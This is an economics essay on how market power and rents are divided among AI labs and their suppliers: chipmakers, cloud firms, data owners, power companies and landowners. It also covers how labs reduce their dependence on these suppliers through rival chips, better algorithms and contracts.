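Suppliers with less bargaining power may have to give customers some of their own shares, and with them a claim on their profits. In October 2025, AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10 percent of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares by buying AMD's processors, and some of them also depend on AMD's share price.

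### The cloud companies' share of the labs

Cloud companies began taking a share of labs' revenue well before Nvidia's programme. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the labs in return for significant equity and, in some cases, rights to a share of revenue. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

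The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power, but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. A cloud company might also learn sensitive technical and commercial information about a lab whose models compete with its own. That access helps solve the auditing problem that any revenue share creates, but it also gives the lab another reason to want to end the arrangement.

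OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, a far larger claim than any chip supplier has on a lab. If a lab spends $30 on running its models for every $100 of revenue, a 20 percent share takes $20 of the remaining $70, or 29 percent of its gross profit. Microsoft obtained these terms when OpenAI needed billions of dollars of computing and had few other places to get it. Microsoft also took a large risk by backing an unproven company, so part of its return is compensation for that risk.

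As OpenAI's alternatives to Microsoft improved, it renegotiated their agreement. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, worth some $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. A further agreement in April 2026 replaced that condition with a fixed end date of 2030, capped the total payments, and let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds.

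In the bargaining model, a change like this follows when a buyer's outside option improves. Once total payments reach the cap, Microsoft earns no more from the revenue share as OpenAI grows, though it still gains as a shareholder and as a seller of cloud services. A neocloud that establishes itself with Nvidia's help may press for similar changes once it can borrow on its own.

### Is the money going in a circle?

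Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on Nvidia systems that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but it has $2.5 billion less cash than before and owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. If those shares prove to be worth only $4 billion, Nvidia has in effect sold the systems for $4 billion, and its reported gross profit overstates what it captured from the lab.

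Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, points to signs that Nvidia is financing more of its sales. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days, and customers owed it $63 billion. Sales to the largest cloud companies grew 13 percent from the previous quarter, while sales to its other data-centre customers, including the neoclouds, grew 25 percent.

Nvidia replies that outside investors are making their own decisions. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, intended to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. Nvidia says each firm will assess a project's customers and cash flow independently. Nvidia may protect investors against a fall in the equipment's value, but for no more than 25 percent of a project, which would leave outsiders with most of the risk. This reply answers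 the criticism less well for the neocloud loans, because lenders base the size of those loans on what happens if Nvidia has to pay.

Kress also argued that demand was broad, forecasting that customers other than the largest cloud companies would represent about half of Nvidia's data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). But that group includes the companies most likely to need Nvidia's financial help, so its growth can't show whether demand depends on that help. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) presents the company's forecast of 70 percent revenue growth in the next fiscal year as an answer to the critics, but that forecast can't settle the question either, because sales that Nvidia financed would count towards the growth.

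Rental prices are better evidence. The typical price of renting an H100 without a long contract rose from about $2.00 an hour in October 2025 to $2.70 in June 2026, although the chip was several years old. If financing had mainly produced unwanted capacity, prices should have fallen. Some start-ups paying these prices may be spending money they raised from Nvidia, but Nvidia's investments look too small to explain most of its sales. Its whole portfolio, including gains, was worth less than the $107.6 billion of data-centre products it sold in the quarter to October. The money that businesses and consumers pay for AI models comes from outside this circular financing, and Anthropic's revenue shows how fast it has been growing.

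## Data, electricity and land

Nvidia can set unusual terms because few companies sell anything comparable. AI companies also pay for text, electricity and land, but each of these has thousands of owners or more. A single owner has little power over price unless the buyer can't easily replace what they sell or the owners bargain as a group. The owner also needs a secure right to refuse to sell, which landowners and power companies mostly have but authors may not.

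### One book and the whole library

A large language model learns from trillions of tokens, so any one publisher supplies a tiny part of its text. Each additional token also helps less than the one before. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the part of a model's error due to limited text is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the number of tokens. That part of the error would rise by 0.03 percent if a publisher with 0.1 percent of the text withdrew it, and by 91 percent if the owners of 90 percent withdrew theirs.

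Suppose a thousand owners each hold 0.1 percent of the text, and a model trained on all of it is worth $10 billion to its developer. If the model's value follows the same curve, it equals $10 billion × (share of text available)^0.28. In the Nash bargaining solution with equal bargaining power, an owner who licenses its text gets half of the value the model would lose without it.

| Share of text held by one licensor | Value lost if it refuses | Payment to the licensor | What the same owners would get separately |
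|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.8m | $1.4m | $1.4m |
| 50% | $1.76bn | $0.88bn | $0.70bn |
| 90% | $4.75bn | $2.38bn | $1.26bn |
| 100% | $10bn | $5bn | $1.40bn |

Real models won't follow this curve exactly, and a publisher with the only good records on some subject may matter more than its share of tokens suggests. But the example shows why owners have trouble organising. A group with half the text earns only about a quarter more than its members would separately, because the developer can train on the other half. Most of the gain comes when the last few owners join, and each of them can do well by staying out and selling alone.

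Texts are substitutes, so pooling them raises the price. Competition authorities would normally treat such a pool as a cartel. Many countries, however, allow collecting societies, which license music or writing on behalf of many owners.

### Does training need a licence?

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that, as of 5 November 2026, the courts had not settled whether this covers AI training. Two trial judges in California had mostly favoured the developers in June 2025. William Alsup held that AI companies could train on books they had legally bought but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had shown too little harm to their sales, and suggested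 that authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both rulings depended on the evidence in each case.

The first decision from an American appeals court reached the opposite conclusion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held in September that this was not fair use and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and its engine only returned passages from existing judgments, so a chatbot developer can argue that its case is different. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond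 Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test that argument almost immediately.

The trial judge in the Ross litigation counted harm to a market for legal AI training data, according to Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. This could greatly affect data prices. The law firm Sterne Kessler thinks some courts may recognise such a market while it is still emerging. If they do, every licence a developer buys will strengthen the next owner's case by helping to show that unlicensed use deprives owners of fees.

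In the European Union, an exception to copyright lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. In November 2026 an Advocate General, whose opinions guide the EU's Court of Justice but don't bind it, considered a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that training an AI model involves copying but says the exception covers it. That part of the opinion is tentative, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

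Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbots that look up articles while answering a question. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that such a chatbot can breach publishers' rights if its answers let readers skip the article or if it gets past a paywall, though anyone may still use the facts. If the court agrees, Google may have to pay to use such articles, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Kitson, 2026). Google could limit the fee by telling its chatbot to report the facts in new words.

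### What owners have been able to charge

Most known data deals are for flat fees. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for its services. Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for Reddit's discussions, and in 2025 Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. These fees buy things besides the right to train on the content, such as fresh news to show in answers and freedom from lawsuits.

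Ten deals at $50 million a year would cost a developer $500 million a year, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and that percentage falls as revenue grows. Smaller owners often get no offer. VG WORT, the German collecting society for writers and publishers, knows of only isolated licences between individual owners and AI companies.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement with authors over 482,460 of the books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91 percent of the books. If lawyers took the maximum 25 percent and administration cost $15 million, about $2,520 would remain for each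 claimed book, which authors and publishers often have to split. Several people have appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

That $3,000 is a poor guide to the price of a licence. At an assumed $15 a copy, Anthropic could have bought all the books for about $7 million, and under Alsup's ruling it could then have trained on them. So Anthropic was paying for the piracy and to avoid the risk that a jury would award up to $150,000 a book. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

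In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, and the author and publisher would split the money equally. After Alsup's ruling, the company had less reason to pay that, unless it wanted a clean digital copy or expected a higher court to disagree.

### Charging by the visit and by the answer

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, introduced a "pay per crawl" scheme in July 2025. When an AI company's crawler requests a page, the website can refuse, let it in free, or reply with a price. The crawler gets the page if the company agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the website.

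A scheme that lets publishers charge AI crawlers for each page gives them something like a secure property right without waiting for a court, but the sums may be small. A newspaper that charged one cent a page for 100,000 articles would receive $1,000, and the developer could go on using the text for years. The developer might also find copies elsewhere. When the scheme began, Google used the same crawler for search and for its AI summaries, so a publisher that blocked it would have lost its place in search results.

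Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard whose first full version came out in December 2025, lets a website publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read. The terms can include a fee for each crawl or for each answer that uses the content. At a tenth of a cent per answer, a billion answers would bring in $1 million. Reddit, Yahoo and other large publishers backed the standard, but no major AI developer had agreed to follow it when it launched.

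Charging per answer works for articles that a chatbot looks up, since the software can record which ones it retrieved. It works poorly for training, because each sentence a model generates depends slightly on an enormous number of texts, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit. A publisher of daily news is therefore better placed to charge than the owner of old novels, because the model can't have learned today's news in training. Szpunar's opinion would also strengthen the publisher's right to charge for that news.

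### A percentage of AI revenue

Collecting societies want to share in the growth of AI income. GEMA, which represents over 100,000 music creators in Germany, began offering an AI licence in September 2024. In *Two components*, GEMA asks for 30 percent of all the net income a provider earns from generating music, including subscriptions. If the provider earns little or nothing, it owes a minimum royalty that depends on how much music its system produces. GEMA applies these terms to any provider in the German market, wherever the training took place.

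The charge seems to work more like a revenue share than a profit share, since subscriptions count towards the total. A music generator with a profit margin below 30 percent would therefore lose money unless it could raise its prices.

The second component applies to later uses of AI-generated music, such as playing it in a shop. The user should pay at least as much as for music written by people. This would remove one reason to choose AI music and so protect the income GEMA already collects, which may be worth more to its members than the 30 percent.

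Music owners are in a stronger position than most writers. GEMA manages such a large share of the songs in its market that it is near the bottom of the table above, and three companies control most recorded music. In late 2025 two of the three settled lawsuits against song generators, Universal with Udio and Warner with Suno, and both generators agreed to license music for new services. But the 30 percent rate makes sense only for a product built on one kind of material. If owners of music, books, news and images each claimed 30 percent of a general chatbot's revenue, their claims would add up to 120 percent.

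In December 2025 an Indian government committee recommended a compulsory blanket licence for training on any content that a developer has lawfully accessed. Copyright owners could not opt out, and developers would owe a share of revenue only once they put a product on sale (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2025). According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, a central body would collect the money, including royalties for past training, and some stakeholders dissented.

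Under this plan, nobody has to persuade the last few owners to join. But owners also lose the power to refuse, so their income depends on the rate the government chooses. At 1 percent, each $1 billion of revenue would produce $10 million, or $10 for each of a million works. In May 2026, when India's plan was still a proposal, Scaria (2026) questioned in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* whether it was really copyright. The payment does look much like a tax, because it doesn't depend on what any owner's work adds to a model.

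### When data earns more

Data is worth more when a developer can't find it elsewhere or recreate it. The cost of recreating it limits what the developer will pay, even for expert material. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using Westlaw's headnotes because they made it easy to frame legal questions. The courts found that Ross infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. If each one saved a drafter half an hour at an assumed $100 an hour, together they were worth about $112,000 as training data.

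Thomson Reuters would have been foolish to license its headnotes to Ross for anything near that amount, since some law firms were already leaving Westlaw for Ross. Thomson Reuters instead used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. An owner that competes downstream can earn more by keeping its data than by licensing it.

Exclusive access can also raise the price of data. Suppose a set of clinical records would add $100 million to one lab's profit if no rival had it, but only $20 million to each of four labs if they all did. The owner could get up to $100 million by selling to one lab exclusively, or up to $80 million by selling to all four. Because the records are private, the owner can charge for access whether or not courts decide that copying them is fair use.

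Developers also pay experts to create new data. Mercor, a company that recruits these experts, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. Most of this is ordinary pay for skilled work rather than rent, and Mercor has to compete with other recruiters that can hire the same people.

### A small part of the cost of computing

Electricity is essential to a data centre but accounts for little of its cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation, models a typical American facility with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, including the cost of capital. Cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to the equipment's power use, and on average the site runs at 71 percent of its capacity. At 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, the annual power bill is:

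1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $591 million

That is 7 percent of the total. The table shows what higher prices would do if nothing else changed.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Annual power bill | Total annual cost | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents | $0.59bn | $8.5bn | – |
| Twice as high | $1.18bn | $9.1bn | 7% |
| Three times as high | $1.77bn | $9.7bn | 14% |
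| Ten times as high | $5.91bn | $13.8bn | 63% |

Electricity's share of the total cost is low partly because processors are so expensive. If cheaper chips cut the total by a third, the share would rise to about 10 percent. It also depends on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at about $13 billion if servers last only three years, which would lower electricity's share to 4.5 percent.

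Most power companies can't raise their prices very far, because a data centre in a well-supplied region can buy from many of them. Without that competition, by Marshall's reasoning, they should be able to, because electricity is so essential and so cheap. The scarce thing is a large supply at a particular place and time. Data centres use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data, but a far larger share in the few places where they cluster. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* describes a "structural timing gap" between the fast growth of AI and the slow construction of power systems.

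If Epoch AI's data centre could rent out its computing for $12 billion a year, it would make $3.5 billion a year after costs. Each year spent waiting for a power connection would lose it that $3.5 billion, about six times its annual power bill. It would still break even if power cost 58 cents a kilowatt-hour, seven times the average. These figures overstate the loss for a developer that can install its chips elsewhere or buy better ones later, but they explain why developers care much more about when they can get power than about what it costs.

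### Who profits from scarce power

A regulated utility can take very little of that $3.5 billion. Its regulator sets prices to cover costs and a fair return, which in the United States is usually a little under 10 percent on shareholders' money. If a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations, half of it from shareholders, it earns about $48 million a year at a return of 9.7 percent. It earns the same whether the data centre is highly profitable or barely survives. A utility has to build more to earn more, so it has good reason to welcome data centres even without a share of their profits.

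Utilities also want protection in case the customer leaves. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved terms that require new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. These take-or-pay commitments protect the utility and its other customers from loss, but do not give the utility any of the gains from AI.

Merchant generators, which sell at market prices, have more to gain. In some regions they receive a reservation fee for being available, based on forecasts of future demand (ITIF, *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, sets this fee by auction. The last column below assumes that the full capacity of a 1-gigawatt power station qualifies for the fee.

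| Year beginning June | Price per megawatt-day in most of the region | Annual income of the power station |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $11m |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $99m |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $120m |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $122m |

An existing station therefore gains $111 million a year without adding any capacity, which is close to pure scarcity rent. For the 1-gigawatt data centre, the 2027 price comes to about $139 million a year, or 1.6 percent of its costs. The same price matters more to households. Politicians had pressed for a price cap, and the last two auctions in the table ended at it. Without the cap, the 2027 price would have been about $530. Political pressure can evidently limit the scarcity price a generator receives, even though its ownership of the power station is secure. ITIF argues that data centres don't inevitably raise household bills, since similar growth in demand has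 not raised prices everywhere.

Long contracts offer generators a steadier income. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation would restart. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Talen's nuclear station in Pennsylvania until 2042, in a contract Talen valued at $18 billion. If Amazon took the full amount for 17 years, it would pay about 6.3 cents a kilowatt-hour. Deliveries will build up gradually, so the actual price may be higher, but it is probably far below the 58 cents in the example. Talen gets a reliable customer and probably some rent, while Amazon keeps most of the value of having the power.

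Turbine makers have fewer competitors. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries build most of the world's large gas turbines, and a data centre that generates its own power needs turbines or a substitute. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, roughly four years of its planned output. If a maker raised its price by $300 a kilowatt, the 1-gigawatt data centre would pay $342 million more for 1,140 megawatts of turbines, about as much as the profit it would lose by waiting five weeks. Substitutes such as smaller engines and fuel cells limit how far prices can rise, and the turbine makers will lose some of their pricing power as they and their competitors expand.

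### Land and Ricardo's theory of rent

David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) explained why some land earns a high rent and other land earns none. Suppose the same labour and seed produce 100 bushels of corn on one field, 90 on a second and 80 on a third. If people need corn from all three, the price must cover the cost of farming the worst field, which earns no rent. Farmers will then pay as much as 10 bushels in rent for the second field and 20 for the best one. Ricardo concluded that high corn prices cause high rents, not the other way round.

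Data-centre sites differ in how quickly and cheaply they can get power. Suppose demand exceeds the number of sites with a grid connection, so some developers build on ordinary land and generate their own electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. For each developer, that costs $472 million a year more than grid power at 8.34 cents. The owner of a connected and permitted site can charge up to that much in extra rent before the developer would prefer ordinary land. Assuming the site covers 1,000 acres, the extra rent could reach $472,000 an acre a year.

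Ordinary land earns none of this premium, because a developer can choose from many similar fields. At $250,000 an acre and a 10 percent cost of capital, 1,000 acres cost $25 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the data centre's cost. But the owner of a field in the middle of the site can hold out for much more once the developer has bought most of the other land, so developers often buy options on all the land before they reveal their plans.

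The option to generate power on site limits the rent that owners of connected land can charge. Even the full $472 million would be only 5.6 percent of the data centre's annual cost. If turbines were unavailable for years, the limit would be closer to $3.5 billion a year, the cost of waiting. Turbine makers and landowners therefore compete for the same money, and a longer wait for turbines makes connected land more valuable.

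The landowner may not keep all of this rent. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* describes an old mill that was valuable for its power connection, pumps and water access rather than for the building. Whoever sells such a site earns rent on equipment that was installed for another purpose. A developer who spends years on grid studies and permits before selling a site is partly recovering that expense, so some of the price is quasi-rent.

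Much of a site's value also comes from public decisions. Prosper Australia, a group that campaigns for land taxes, argues that a site's value rises sharply as soon as a government approves a data centre there, and wants governments to charge for the approval. Governments and utilities can also reduce a site's value by refusing a permit or giving the electricity to someone else.

More power lines would reduce the rent on sites whose only advantage is an early grid connection. Sites close to users and major fibre-optic routes should keep more of their rent. Buyers have paid several million dollars an acre for land in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. But developers can train a model almost anywhere with enough power, so landowners in Virginia compete with those in Texas and Norway to host training.

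## How buyers reduce their dependence: rival chips, own designs and better algorithms

A developer that finds Virginia too expensive can train its next model in Texas. Switching to a different processor takes longer, but the money saved by avoiding the current supplier's high margin helps cover the cost of switching.

Suppose Nvidia charges $100 for hardware that costs $25 to make, a gross margin of 75 percent, which is about what it earns now. A large customer designs its own chip, which does 70 percent as much work per dollar of manufacturing cost. The customer then needs about $36 worth of manufacturing to match the Nvidia hardware. If a design partner charges double that to cover its own costs and profit, the customer pays $71 and saves $29. If the chip programme also costs $2 billion a year in engineers and software, the customer would break even if it would otherwise spend $7 billion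 a year with Nvidia.

Nvidia could discourage the project by cutting its price to $71, a gross margin of 65 percent. The customer would then gain nothing from its own chip, even if the design work were free. But unless Nvidia could limit the discount to its largest customers, it would give up $29 of every $100 in revenue. As long as it can sell everything it makes, it has good reason to take the high margin now and face stronger competition later.

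That competition takes years to arrive. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom had worked together for about 18 months when they announced a processor in October 2025, and OpenAI expected to install the first ones by the end of 2026. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015 but started selling them for customers' data centres only this year. Anthropic also spent years building software that assigns work to four makes of chip, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

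### Chips from Google and Amazon

Lundy (2026), in *The House/Fab Always Wins*, a start-up investor's newsletter, estimates that Google's seventh-generation tensor processing unit (TPU) gives about 90 percent of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell for perhaps 44 percent less per chip. The same performance would therefore cost 38 percent less. But Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, should roughly halve the price of computing, so Google has to keep improving its chips to preserve the discount.

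Google Cloud had over 100 significant TPU customers by October 2026, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google called sales of TPU systems a meaningful contributor to its cloud growth but gave no figure. Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion in 2027, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). That would be about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their latest annual rate.

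Amazon's chip business, which includes general-purpose processors as well as its Trainium AI chip, had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by the summer (Chen, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, 2026). Amazon says its chips saved customers over $2 billion in the third quarter, and it plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027 (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). It has scheduled the next version of Trainium for the second half of 2027, and that version should have about ten times the computing power of the current one (金融界, *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速*, 2026).

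OpenAI may be the most informative example of a customer reducing its dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia has invested in it and guaranteed its Ohio leases, yet OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and use its Broadcom chip, according to reports collected by Parekh. OpenAI can still threaten to install these chips anywhere except the Ohio site, but it had also committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030, which limits how much business it could move away from Nvidia.

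### The same factories

Nvidia's competitors mostly depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia. TSMC makes chips for all of them, and the same three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory. Lundy reported in June that TSMC was raising prices for 3-nanometre wafers by about 15 percent in the second half of 2026 and packaging prices by 10 to 20 percent a year. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory were getting only half to two-thirds of what they asked for.

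Switching to less efficient chips can even increase demand for these suppliers. In the example above, the customer's own chip needs $36 of manufacturing instead of $25 for the same work. If TSMC and the memory makers then raised their prices by 20 percent, while the design partner's charge and Nvidia's price stayed the same, the customer's saving would fall from $29 to about $21. The manufacturers would have taken a quarter of what the customer gained by leaving Nvidia.

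The design partner can also become a creditor. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Broadcom, which helps design TPUs, has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent interest. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Much of that interest would compensate Broadcom for risk, but Anthropic would still have replaced some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Broadcom.

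TSMC is harder to replace because a leading-edge factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that each new manufacturing process reopens the competition. Intel led the industry until it ran into trouble with its 10-nanometre process and TSMC moved ahead. Intel is now trying to catch up, but Lundy notes that its foundry lost $10.3 billion last year and, as of June, had no committed customer for its most advanced process. TSMC could lose its lead, but its customers can't bring that about quickly.

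### Better algorithms

Labs can also reduce their need for chips by finding better ways to train models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many tests into a single measure of capability, C. They assume that C = k log F + b, where F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They found k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

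e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, which may be wrong. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods 3.7 times, a combined gain of only about 1.9 times a year. Some improvements work much better in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A small company can't use those improvements to make up for its lack of chips.

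Anthropic's chief science officer, who has better data, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, though the largest may have taken more.

At $2.70 an hour for an H100, and assuming the chip runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million. That is 2 percent of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that money went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). A lab that makes its final training runs six times cheaper therefore saves little unless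 running experiments and serving customers also become cheaper. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### When efficiency raises spending on chips

More efficient algorithms can raise total spending on chips because cheaper AI attracts more use. If a better algorithm cuts the number of chips needed for each task to a sixth, chip prices stay the same, and AI companies pass on the whole saving, whether spending on chips rises depends on the price elasticity of demand for AI and on chips' share of the cost of AI.

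| Elasticity of demand | Chip spending if chips are the whole cost (was 1) | Chip spending if chips are half the cost (was 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 0.49 |

When chips are the whole cost of AI, its price falls to a sixth of its old level, and spending on chips rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1. When chips are half the cost, the price falls only to 58 percent of its old level, and the elasticity must exceed 3.3 for spending on chips to rise. People who expect cheaper AI to sell more chips often overlook this second case. It is realistic for a lab, since Anthropic's computing bill was 48 percent of its revenue in the second quarter, although that bill also covers buildings and electricity.

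So far spending has risen strongly. The number of tokens processed by Amazon's Bedrock service grew almost 17-fold in a year, and 鲍 reports that large American companies' spending on it reached nearly seven times the previous year's level. These figures can't be used to calculate an elasticity because they cover different customers and the models also became much better, so a company may now be paying for an AI agent that didn't work last year.

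Labs can also use the savings from better algorithms to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, while better algorithms alone would add about 0.3. The rest has to come from more computing, so a lab that stopped adding chips would fall behind its competitors.

AI that helps with research could further increase demand for chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast, and it becomes twice as fast only if the lab also doubles its research computing. Each chip is more valuable when there are more good ideas to test, so the lab has reason to buy more chips.

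### Ways around ASML

ASML's challengers are mostly at an earlier stage than Nvidia's. Substrate, an American start-up, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. In October 2025 it said it hoped to start production by 2028. It intends to make chips itself instead of selling machines, so it would compete with TSMC as well as ASML. Printing fine lines in a laboratory is much easier than printing millions of reliable chips, so 2028 looks very optimistic.

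xLight, another American company, is developing a more powerful light source that would work with ASML's machines. The US government agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in it. Success would probably help ASML sell machines, but xLight could claim part of the profit if chipmakers came to depend on its light.

China has the strongest reason to replace ASML, which has never been allowed to sell it EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". Reuters also noted that chipmakers began commercial production with EUV in 2019, 18 years after ASML had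 a working prototype. At that pace, China would reach commercial production in about 2043. Chinese engineers know that the method works, which should help, but they can't buy the German mirrors that ASML uses.

Chinese factories make advanced chips on older machines by exposing each wafer several times. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that China's largest foundry, SMIC, charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for advanced chips and got less than a third as many good chips from a wafer. If TSMC charges $18,000 for a wafer with 60 good chips, each chip costs $300. If SMIC charges $26,000 for a wafer with 20 good chips, each costs $1,300. A buyer can afford an extra $1,000 on a processor worth $30,000. The larger problem is that each factory produces so few good chips, so this method does more to limit the price ASML can charge than to replace its machines.

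### Contracts and second suppliers

While buyers wait for alternatives, they can protect themselves with long contracts. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But such take-or-pay commitments make it expensive to switch if a better chip appears. All three companies also compete with Anthropic in AI and may put their own needs first during a shortage.

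Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). With leases of that length, a lab that controls a powered site can invite chip suppliers to compete for it every five years. It has less freedom to do so if it rents chips and power together from a cloud company.

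A buyer can also pay in advance. Paying a memory maker $10 billion two years early costs the buyer $2.1 billion at a 10 percent cost of capital, so paying early makes sense if the price would otherwise rise by more than 21 percent. The money can help finance a new factory, which eventually lowers prices for everyone. But because the buyer pays first, it needs a contract that the supplier can't easily renegotiate.

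Second sourcing means keeping at least two suppliers for the same input. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on processors and moves a tenth of its orders to a second supplier that charges 20 percent more. This costs an extra $800 million a year. The lab still saves money if the threat of moving more orders lowers the main supplier's price by more than about 2.2 percent.

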